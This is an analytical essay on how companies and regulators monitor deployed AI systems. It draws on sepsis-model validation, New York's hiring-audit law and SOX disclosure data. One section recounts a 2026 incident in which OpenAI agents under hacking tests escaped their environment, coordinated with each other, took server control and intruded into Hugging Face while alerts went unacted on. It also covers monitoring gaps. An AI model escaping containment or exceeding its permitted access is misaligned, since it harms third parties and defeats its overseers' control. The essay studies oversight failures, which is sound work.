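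Splitting the sample by scanner helps even more. About 6 of the 20 confirmed cases come from the new scanner. The system should catch about 5 of these, but it now catches about 1. An alarm that fires when the system catches 1 or fewer has a false-alarm rate of 0.16%. It fires in about 81% of months after the fall, compared with 24% for the strict overall alarm. The staff do no extra matching, but they do have to think of the split, and false alarms add up if they watch dozens of subgroups. Scanner, site and software version are sensible splits to start with, because the hospital knows when each changes.

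A regulator could use the same arithmetic to write a result rule, which might require a company to detect a 20-point fall in sensitivity within two months, nine times out of ten. The hospital would just about meet this standard by confirming a fifth of its images. Confirming a tenth would fall short with either threshold in the table, unless the hospital also split the results by scanner. An inspector could check whether the standard is met from the sample size and the threshold, without waiting for a real failure, provided the sample is random and the ground truth is sound.

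### Late, missing and altered outcomes

The table shows a favourable case, because radiologists read the hospital's images within hours. Each month between the system's output and its confirmation adds another 40 missed cases. If ground truth took six months to arrive, even a hospital that confirmed every case would miss about 280 extra collapsed lungs before it noticed the failure. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, describe ground truth after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

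While a company waits for the real outcome, it can use an early stand-in. In cancer screening, someone whom the system cleared may be diagnosed two years later, but a second specialist can reread a sample of the scans within days. The specialist may miss the same faint tumour as the system, so the company should compare the rereadings with the diagnoses as they come in. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *AI Application Operations*, which presents a framework they developed with Swedish companies, agencies and hospitals. They recommend that teams choose early stand-ins before building a system, treat any thresholds based on them as provisional, and give the most weight to evidence from actual use.

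For some decisions, such as rejecting a job applicant, ground truth never arrives. The company then either pays to create some, for example by having people reassess a random sample of rejected applicants, or accepts that it doesn't know its detection rate.

An alert can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a system warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the doctor gives antibiotics at once and the patient recovers without meeting the definition of sepsis, the useful alert will look like a false alarm in the records.

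The error can also make a system look better than it is. An alert may prompt a blood test that finds a mild case nobody would otherwise have recorded. Equally mild cases among patients without an alert go unrecorded, so the system appears to catch a larger share of all cases than it does. The X-ray hospital has a similar problem, because a radiologist who sees the label "routine" may look less carefully and agree with it.

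Hospitals can reduce these errors by having someone reread a sample of images without seeing the system's ranking. They can also record a new system's scores for a few months without showing them to anyone, which gives a baseline the system hasn't influenced. Once the alerts are live, withholding some at random would give the least biased comparison, but this is hard to justify if the hospital believes the alerts save lives.

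### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how long a poor system can stay in use before anyone publishes an independent evaluation. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, developed the model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The study was retrospective, using completed stays from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

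Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The model predicted it with an area under the curve of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This figure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it, so a coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. (It does not mean that the model classified 63% of patients correctly, as MedCity News (2021) put it.)

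The model also raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients, according to MedCity News. Only 7% of stays involved sepsis, so even if the model had caught every case, most of the patients it flagged must not have had it. Wong told the outlet that the model "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice". A hospital that counted alerts might have concluded from the high number that the model was working.

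The two scores differ partly because they rely on different ground truths. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan team considered those codes imprecise and used a different definition of when sepsis begins. The timing is important because a warning that arrives after the doctor has diagnosed sepsis is of little use. Two honest teams can therefore score the same model very differently. If a monitoring plan requires tracking "accuracy" without defining the outcome, the provider can choose whichever definition gives the higher score.

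The study covers one health system, and the model may have done better or worse elsewhere. The study appeared in June 2021, 20 months after the last hospital stay in the data. The comparison needed only stored scores and patient records, so other hospitals that used the model could probably have run it themselves much sooner.

### What companies measure in practice

Naveed and colleagues, in a review cited by Jönsson and colleagues, found that most monitoring of AI systems still focuses on technical measures such as response time, accuracy and drift, with much less attention to fairness, privacy and effects on the business. Since these measures include accuracy, at least some companies do score their systems against outcomes, but as the X-ray example shows, a serious failure can go unnoticed in a single accuracy figure.

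Participants in the NIST workshops offered two explanations for poor choices of measure. One is the streetlight effect, in which people search where data are easy to get. Uptime and input drift, for example, can be measured from the first day without asking radiologists, so they are natural candidates. The other is Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If a regulator judged hospitals by their number of drift alarms, hospitals could lower the number by raising their alarm thresholds.

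Workshop participants also called for agreed thresholds that would trigger a review, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results. They had no settled view on how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" This evidence is limited because the workshop material consists of opinions, which NIST staff took from notes, a chat log and shared documents, the literature review stops at June 2025, and Rao and colleagues did not measure how many companies have each problem. But if so many specialists couldn't say what to measure or how often, a law that only requires companies to monitor "actively and systematically" will probably produce very uneven results.

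How often to check depends on how fast harm builds up and how fast evidence accumulates. With 20 confirmed collapsed lungs a month, the hospital gets less than one a day, so checking the figures every hour would add nothing. The hospital would do better to confirm more cases. For AI agents, frequent checks can be worthwhile, because the evidence is in the logs within seconds and serious harm may take only days.

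### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much timing matters with agents. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally, without the safeguards it uses for customers, when agents got out of the test environment. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the account of how Hugging Face found the intrusion comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

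- Around 26 May: a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- 5 July: after an internal server failed, another alert led staff to discover that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July.
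- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had found and dealt with an intrusion by an AI agent earlier that week. It didn't know whose model was behind it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: OpenAI's security tool raised a further alert. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first.
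- 20 July: OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face had therefore contained the intrusion at least four days before OpenAI linked its own logs to it. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is a fair description of what happened on its own network. But the alert of 19 July concerned separate activity on that network that played no part in the intrusion, so OpenAI found the link partly by luck.

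Before the technical report came out, Forlini (2026) argued in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of what its agents were doing, this would cast doubt on its ability to monitor them. According to the report, OpenAI was partly aware. It received one alert two weeks before the intrusion and another six days before, and staff investigated both. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July that the agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered.

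The company also had a gap in coverage. It used AI models to check other models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had concentrated on internal coding work and paid less attention to research tests like this one. Hugging Face, by contrast, used AI to sort through its security signals, and a combination of several signals exposed the intruder. Its staff then had AI models analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face says took hours instead of days.

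The agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. A weekly review of the logs could easily have come too late, and a monthly one almost certainly would have. Hugging Face and OpenAI have since set much shorter limits. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that weekends had been a weak point, and the intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. If the alert pages them, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

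OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is the company's own estimate, and it improved the monitoring after learning exactly what had gone wrong. It is also unclear how much a faster alert would have helped on 27 June, when the on-call staff received the alert, traced it to the right test and still let the test run.

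## Making findings change decisions inside the company

OpenAI's alert of 27 June was accurate, but it didn't lead anyone to stop the test.

The hospital with the new scanner could fail in the same way. Suppose an analyst splits May's results by scanner and sees that the system caught only one of six collapsed lungs on the new machine. She tells the radiology manager, who says the IT department is responsible for software. IT considers the ranking of patients a clinical matter and forwards her email to the provider, whose support desk opens a ticket and asks for more examples. The hospital's AI committee discusses the finding in July and asks for an update in September. Each response is sensible and documented, but meanwhile 40 more patients a month than before wait for hours.

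Decoupling has several causes, and an inspector can often tell them apart by the traces they leave.

### Committees without power

A company may set up monitoring mainly because customers, insurers and regulators expect a responsible company to have it, as Meyer and Rowan argued of formal structures in general. A large customer's questionnaire asks whether the company has an AI oversight committee, so the company forms one. Its members may take the work seriously, but nobody has decided which decisions they should be able to change. The sign is in the minutes. Members "note" findings and request updates, and after a year they can't name a decision that came out differently because of them. (If the system had no serious failures that year, this means little, so an inspector should start from findings that called for a change.)

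Naming one owner for each finding helps, because one person can't share the blame for an unanswered finding the way ten committee members can. For the X-ray system, the owner should be the head of radiology, because she controls the reading queue. The procedure might give her five working days to respond in writing with either a change or a reason for not making one.

The people who find problems often have no power over releases. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) cites research by Ali and colleagues, who found that ethics staff in technology companies rely on diplomatic persuasion because they lack formal authority, and take a personal risk when they press a point. An inspector can look for compliance staff who learned of a release after it happened, or whose objections appear nowhere in the release records.

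The remedy is to give staff the authority to stop the system, which works best when the stop is narrow and easy to reverse. A radiologist on shift could have the power to take one scanner's images out of the automatic queue, and need the head of radiology's approval only to put them back. Switching off the whole system would do more harm, since patients on the other scanners would lose a ranking that still works, so fewer people should be able to do that alone. If nobody has used a power in three years, the system may be excellent, or using the power may end careers. Asking when someone last used it and how that person has fared since can help show which is true.

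### Alarms closed without a change

Most alarms are false, so someone who has cleared fifty false ones will probably clear the next one quickly too. The signs are easy to find in a ticketing system: dozens of alarms closed within minutes of each other at the end of the month, the same alarm returning every week with the comment "known issue", or a threshold raised shortly after it was crossed.

A preset threshold with a default action settles what staff do while they are unsure whether an alarm is real. The earlier alarm based on the new scanner's sampled cases would go off falsely only about once in 52 years. Suppose that when it goes off, a radiologist has to glance at every image from that scanner on arrival until someone shows that the alarm was false. The scanner produces about 3,000 images a month, so at a minute each this takes less than two hours a day. If staff need three days to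 clear a false alarm, it takes up about five hours of a radiologist's time. Without the rule, each day staff spend discussing a real alarm leaves at least one more patient with a collapsed lung waiting for hours.

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule has the same kind of default. On 27 June the default was the opposite, and the test continued because nobody had established that it should stop.

The people who set a threshold can defeat the rule by setting it too leniently or changing it when it becomes inconvenient. They should set it before the system goes live, when nobody yet knows whose project it will interrupt, and record every later change with a reason and the approval of someone outside the team.

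### Measures chosen for the auditor

Power (1997) argues in *The Audit Society* that auditing changes the work it is supposed to check. Auditors can't observe most of what an organisation does, so they examine the procedures, sign-offs and records it uses to check itself. This gives the organisation a reason to expand whatever leaves records. Power says the audit can then end up in a separate office, cut off from the real work, or it can take over, so that people begin to treat the recordable part of their job as the whole job.

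At the hospital, the best monitoring may be a radiologist who phones the provider to complain that the rankings look odd this week. The call leaves no record, so an auditor gives the hospital no credit for it. If the hospital replaces such calls with a monthly form recording uptime and images processed, its monitoring becomes easier to audit but worse at finding collapsed lungs. Power drew mostly on British institutions and did not count how often this happens, but his argument helps explain why means–ends decoupling might be common among conscientious organisations.

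Warning signs include a list of metrics that matches the audit checklist item by item, and staff who can't remember learning anything new from the dashboard. Drafters can counter this by requiring the company to write next to each metric which failure would change it, and by roughly how much. At the hospital, "images processed" would fail this test. The phone calls can continue if someone keeps a one-line note of each.

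### Courts that accept the structure as proof

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without saying in detail what employers had to do. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded. They created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the way to comply, and courts gradually came to agree. In Edelman's account, the organisations the law was meant to govern helped decide what it required, a process she called legal endogeneity.

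Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for cases in which the judge inferred fair treatment from the presence of such a structure, without asking whether it worked. This deference increased over time, and was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power and when the judge had to rule on features of the organisation that nobody could observe directly. The opinions can't show how many of these employers had discriminated, so the study does not measure how often the judges were wrong.

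AI monitoring seems vulnerable to the same process. Article 72 of the AI Act requires "proportionate" monitoring without defining it, few outsiders can observe whether monitoring works, and companies and their consultants will have written thousands of plans before a court interprets the article. If regulators start to justify their decisions by citing the existence of a committee, a certificate or a plan that follows the template, they are probably deferring in Edelman's sense.

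Drafters can write the mandate so that a monitoring programme counts in a company's favour only if the company shows it has found and corrected failures, including ones planted as tests. Inspectors can then pick ten closed findings at random and trace each to the patient, applicant or customer concerned.

### When a promise becomes practice

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when companies keep a formal promise to police themselves. Some facilities had committed to look for, report and prevent their own environmental violations under a federal policy that offered lower penalties in return. Short and Toffel compared how the facilities' compliance practices and results changed afterwards, depending on how regulators had treated them.

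Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their word, so self-regulation is less useful where it is most needed.

The results on surveillance and threats are fairly consistent, though they look contradictory. Managers who expect regular inspections have a lasting reason to keep monitoring, while a manager who signs because of a threatening letter may mainly want to end the threat, which signing does. The facilities chose whether to commit, so some of the difference may reflect what kind of company signs under threat. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace deterrence-based enforcement. For the AI Act, the surveillance result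 makes the slow appointment of national authorities more serious, because a company that writes a sincere monitoring plan in 2027 may have no inspector checking that it keeps following the plan.

Structures that begin as symbols can also come to affect decisions. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show. To keep up appearances, the agency recruited people who understood the procedure, and as they gained influence they began to apply it in earnest. Similarly, if a company hires a capable monitoring team to impress its customers, the team may insist a few years later that managers listen to its findings.

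In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) provide broader evidence on programmes much like those Edelman studied. They combined federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of their diversity programmes. Programmes that assigned responsibility for results, for example to a dedicated manager or a task force, led to the broadest increases in the share of women and Black employees in management. Diversity training and diversity evaluations of managers were the least effective, although they worked better in organisations that had also assigned responsibility. This supports naming an owner, and it is evidence against treating every office or committee as merely symbolic.

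Tilcsik's agency is a single case, and it took years to change. Regulators can reasonably hope that a monitoring program that exists only on paper will eventually affect decisions, but a patient with a collapsed lung can't wait for the staff to turn over. Accepting a thin monitoring plan makes sense in its first year if the company has given someone the time and authority to improve it, but it makes much less sense if the plan is still thin in its fourth year.

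### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the longest public record of a recurring duty to check AI. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and racial group, then divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination worth investigating.

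Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to act on the impact ratio. An employer can publish a figure of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it, although other discrimination laws still apply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the law relies on job seekers to make informed choices, and on employers and software companies to respond with fairer tools. For that to work, job seekers have to find the audits.

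Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audit reports and candidate notices as if applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, the students found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These figures don't show that the other 95% broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of humans. For example, an employer that ranks applicants solely by a software score needs an audit. Another employer using the same software doesn't need one if it gives the score 30% of the weight and the interview 40%, and never uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

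An employer that hasn't posted an audit may use no automated tool, use one the law doesn't cover, be unaware of the law, or have commissioned an audit and chosen not to publish the results. Its website looks the same to an outsider in every case. Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply but can't calculate how many don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

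The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool covered by the law. Filing neither would itself be a breach, and an inspector could check a signed statement against the employer's software contracts and hiring procedure.

The published audits are also a poor guide to whether the tools are biased. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports that covered 116 audits up to November 2024. They judged the audits inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because many applicants' sex or race was missing from the data. Suppose the example above had 50 more applicants who left the question about sex blank, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 50 of 150 women, and their impact ratio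 drops from 0.8 to 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for such missing data, they found that many tools could fall below 0.8.

According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Employers with worse figures may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, or that a fine was cheaper than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. The section "Getting companies to report the weaknesses they find" discusses how disclosure can be penalised. Some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which made it harder to see whether a tool had improved.

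### An agency that waited for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

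According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department took those 32 companies from published lists of companies that had posted audits, so they were among the most visibly compliant in the city. The 17 problems therefore concern the quality of those audits and can't be used to estimate how many employers failed to post a required audit.

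The department relied mainly on complaints, but the Comptroller's staff found that 75% of their test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer instead. The department also had a formal workbook for investigations and access to the city's technology office, but hardly used either. This gap between policy and practice inside the regulator (policy–practice decoupling) probably made things easier for companies with weak audits.

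The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. But it rarely looks beyond complaints and doesn't receive most of them, so it would be unlikely to have such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

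Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no proactive investigative powers, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive enforcement. If the Comptroller is right, the department could enforce the law proactively without new legislation. The department has since gained more money and staff and a commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, Sam Levine. WilmerHale predicts in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that enforcement will become more aggressive and sophisticated across the department's work.

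### Eight developers and fourteen requirements

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos offer rare evidence of how the people who build AI systems respond to monitoring duties. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of a start-up that makes training and support software for industry. None of its products counted as high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare. In November 2025 he brought together eight colleagues (three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner) for 90 minutes. They discussed 14 requirements from the AI Act, proposed ways to meet each, and plotted the proposals by impact and effort.

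They were keen on automatic logging because they already wanted better records for debugging. One engineer explained that customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete, and that with the new logs "we can trace exactly what happened". The company already met some other requirements, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI.

Technical documentation and formal risk management both fell in the chart's "Money Pit" corner, for high effort and low impact. The developers called the documentation's benefit beyond compliance "negligible", and felt that the risk process served auditors and had little to do with how they found risks while testing and reviewing code. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos infer that developers will treat a duty as box-ticking if they think only an auditor benefits from it.

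The company already held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and had policies and procedures at the top. Yet one developer reported afterwards not having known how much the team's work had in common with the law. Such a certificate can be accurate without showing much about what the engineers do.

Post-market monitoring was rated in or near the "quick wins", with high impact and low effort. The planned action was to write a plan based on the Commission's template, which did not yet exist, and to use the new logs and more structured customer feedback. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't include checking the system's outputs against confirmed outcomes, which is usually the expensive part. Developers' enthusiasm helps get a duty carried out, but it may be a poor guide to whether the duty will catch failures, especially those that harm people who aren't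 customers.

The evidence is thin because the study covered only eight people at one company and measured their attitudes immediately after a session led by the colleague responsible for compliance. Two participants wrote that they had come to see regulation as a possible source of improvements, but seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. The study does not show whether the new attitudes last through a busy release or lead to more repairs. Drafters could still take one easy step based on it, which is to require records that can serve both engineers and inspectors, such as debugging logs, before inventing new ones.

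### Governance inversion and proxy compliance

In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) proposes that more regulation may leave companies with less control over their AI systems. On this hypothesis, new rules lead a company to spread responsibility across legal, risk, ethics and technology departments, and to create visible bodies with little power. Outside suppliers control more of the technology, and overlapping procedures slow down anyone who tries to intervene. The description fits the case of the hospital analyst whose finding went from radiology to IT to the provider to a committee.

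Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it or claim that it holds everywhere. Diversity research by Kalev and colleagues suggests that the effect depends on what a company adds, since structures that assigned responsibility did better than those that didn't. Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring how long companies take to correct a confirmed failure before and after a new rule takes effect. If it is right, companies that add more committees should become slower to correct failures.

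*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how good paperwork and serious harm could coexist without anyone being careless. A provider chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. A deployer then decides how closely to monitor. Monitoring produces evidence, which can lead to a penalty for the provider and compensation for the deployer. But a deployer that can't easily switch to another system has little leverage and gains less from the evidence, so it monitors less. The provider then faces a smaller risk of penalties and does less to reduce harm.

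Openness brings the provider only expense and exposure to penalties, so the provider is exactly as open as customers or certifiers demand. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the provider meets this visible minimum but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the provider does nothing, and each unit of mitigation subtracts from it directly. The chance that evidence comes to light is 1 − e^(−t−m), where t is openness and m is the deployer's monitoring. The required minimum for t is 0.2. Switching costs of s reduce the deployer's compensation to 1/(1 + s) of what it would otherwise be.

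| Setting | Switching cost | Provider's openness | Deployer's monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no independent audit | 9 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to switch, with independent audit | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The provider's openness is 0.2 in all three rows, but the chance of harm goes from 37% to zero, so an inspector who looked only at openness would miss the change. In the last row, the deployer stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find. In this model, little monitoring can therefore occur with either the best or the worst outcome.

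The independent audit alone produces the result in that row. It raises the provider's expected penalty so much that removing all harm becomes the cheapest option, however hard it is for the deployer to switch. This result depends on the size of the audit effect, which Burnat and Davidson chose for illustration, and a weaker audit would leave some harm in place. The model also leaves out any commercial reward for going beyond the minimum. If hospitals paid more for an X-ray system whose results they could check for themselves, its provider might allow those checks without being required to.

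## Getting companies to report the weaknesses they find

Suppose the X-ray system's provider receives the analyst's finding, and its engineers confirm that the system misjudges images from the new scanner. If the provider tells the thirty other hospitals that own the same scanner, each can take those images out of the automatic queue this week. But the news will worry customers, help competitors, and give the lawyer of any patient harmed since March a dated document showing what the company knew. The provider could instead repair the model in the next update and tell nobody.

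Finance chiefs face a similar temptation to hide weaknesses. Since 2004, Sarbanes-Oxley has required them to disclose any material weakness in financial controls every year, and researchers can later use restatements to check whether they did.

### How many companies had warned investors

*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors could be linked to weak controls. All of them should have disclosed a material weakness in the control reports they filed with the original, incorrect accounts, but only 32.4% did. The others reported effective controls, and their auditors agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness also fell over time.

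Researchers who count only reported weaknesses can't tell a company with sound controls from one that doesn't report its weaknesses. Every company in this sample had weak controls, so Rice and Weber could compare those that reported them with those that didn't. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were large, needed to raise outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for work other than the audit. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had a record of control problems or restatements, had recently changed managers or auditors, or had an auditor who put more effort into the audit.

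Some of these companies probably didn't know about their weakness, and others probably knew and chose not to disclose it. Auditor effort most likely matters because an auditor who looks harder finds more. The need for capital seems to affect the decision to disclose, since a company about to sell shares has more to lose from bad news. New managers can blame a weakness on their predecessors, and a company that has already admitted one has less of a reputation to protect. If AI providers behave similarly, a regulator should expect the least candour from a large, successful provider that is raising money.

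A sample of restating companies leaves out some of the most candid companies, because a company that reported a weakness in time and fixed it may never have needed to restate. It also leaves out companies that kept quiet about a weakness and whose errors nobody found. Nobody knows which group is larger, so 32.4% could be too low or too high for companies in general. Rice and Weber are especially cautious about their result for large audit firms, because auditors also influence whether a company restates. Hindsight matters too, because a control that looked adequate in March can look obviously weak once someone finds the error it missed.

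Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) later studied 659 companies that restated their financial statements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of them had reported a material weakness before the restatement and 525 had not. When they restated, 314 of those 525 admitted that their controls had been weak. The share of companies with weak controls that had warned investors was therefore 30% if only those 314 of the 525 had weak controls, and 20% if all 525 did.

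### Restatements from 2013 to 2022

More recent data come from the Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, which covers 5,793 restatements announced from 2013 to 2022. The Center is affiliated with the main US professional body for accountants. Mayer Brown's *CAQ report on financial statement restatement trends* breaks the total into 1,352 "Big R" restatements, in which investors could no longer rely on the original accounts, and 4,441 "little r" restatements, which corrected smaller errors. The Center left out 1,155 restatements by special purpose acquisition companies (shell companies that raise money to buy a business) because most of them followed a single SEC statement in 2021 about how to account for warrants.

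The Center concluded that companies' disclosures of material weaknesses did not predict restatements. The most quoted figures come from *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025), congressional subcommittee testimony in favour of exempting more companies from attestation. Cunningham said that only 8–26% of the control reports before a material restatement cited the relevant issue, while 50–60% did so only afterwards.

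Cunningham quotes the Center's report in an endnote, and the quoted passage differs from this summary in three ways. The 8–26% range applies only to Big R restatements. A control report counts if it cites "at least one accounting issue" behind the restatement, so a company that mentioned one of four problems would count as having given a warning. The 50–60% range holds in eight of the ten years, and it measures how often later reports disclosed a material weakness, whether or not that weakness matched the issue behind the restatement. Cunningham's first figure is therefore sound, and if anything may overstate how often companies gave a warning, but it isn't directly comparable with the second.

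| Study | Restatements | What counted as a warning | Share with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Weber | Those linked to weak controls | Any material weakness reported during the misstatement period | 32.4% |
| Rice, Weber and Wu | 659 companies, 2004–2010 | Any material weakness reported before the restatement | 20% |
| Center for Audit Quality | Big R only, 2013–2022 | At least one of the accounting issues behind the restatement | 8–26% |

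The differences between these figures partly reflect the definitions, so they don't show that companies became less candid after 2010.

Control reports still contain some information. The Center for Audit Quality's *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024) notes that companies with reported weaknesses were more likely to restate than companies with effective controls. Part of this link exists because many companies reported a weakness only after announcing a restatement. A reported weakness can also be real but too general to help anyone find the error. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* shows that in fiscal 2021, 71.5% of the management reports that found ineffective controls cited a lack of trained accounting staff. An investor who reads such a report learns that errors are more likely, but not whether to look for them in revenue, tax or debt. Similarly, the X-ray provider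 could truthfully tell hospitals that its monitoring team was short of staff, and no hospital would think to check its new scanner.

### What a clean report is worth

When a company reports effective controls, an investor wants to know how likely the company is to have a serious weakness anyway. That depends on how common serious weaknesses are and what share of the companies that have one report it.

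Suppose that 10% of companies have a serious weakness, that 32.4% of those report it, and that no company with sound controls reports one by mistake. Out of 1,000 companies, 100 have a weakness, and about 68 of those don't report it. Those 68 file clean reports, as do the 900 sound companies, for a total of about 968. A clean report therefore lowers the probability of a serious weakness only from 10% to 7.0%.

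In general, if p is the share of companies with a weakness and r is the share of those companies that report it, the probability that a company with a clean report has a weakness is p(1 − r) ÷ (1 − pr). The table shows this probability for other values of p and r.

| Share of weak companies that report | If 10% of companies are weak | If 30% of companies are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 25.5% |
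| 32.4% | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

About 53% of companies with a weakness would have to report it for a clean report to halve the probability that a company has one, from 10% to 5%. An adverse report is much more informative because, on these assumptions, it proves that the company has a weakness.

The 10% is an assumption, and the real share is hard to estimate. According to Audit Analytics, auditors found ineffective controls in 5.8% of their fiscal 2021 reports. If those reports covered 32.4% of the audited companies with weaknesses, about 18% of audited companies had one, and a clean report would leave the risk at about 13%. But management found ineffective controls in 23.7% of its own reports, and the same calculation would mean that 73% of companies had weak controls, which is hard to believe. The reporting rate must be well above 32.4% in some parts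 of the market, probably among small companies that readily admit to having too few accountants. The 7.0% therefore illustrates how little a clean report can lower the risk, and isn't an estimate for any particular company.

The same formula works for AI. If only a third of providers with a serious failure report it, a hospital choosing between two X-ray systems should barely change its view of a system's safety after seeing twelve months of clean monitoring reports. The hospital could learn more by asking each provider for the last three failures it found, because a provider that can describe them in detail at least has a monitoring programme that finds failures.

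### Companies that warned fared no better

Rice, Weber and Wu then looked at four outcomes for the 659 companies after their restatements: SEC enforcement, class-action lawsuits, the replacement of the chief executive or chief financial officer within a year, and a change of auditor. They compared companies that had warned investors with those that hadn't, adjusting for the size and duration of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction.

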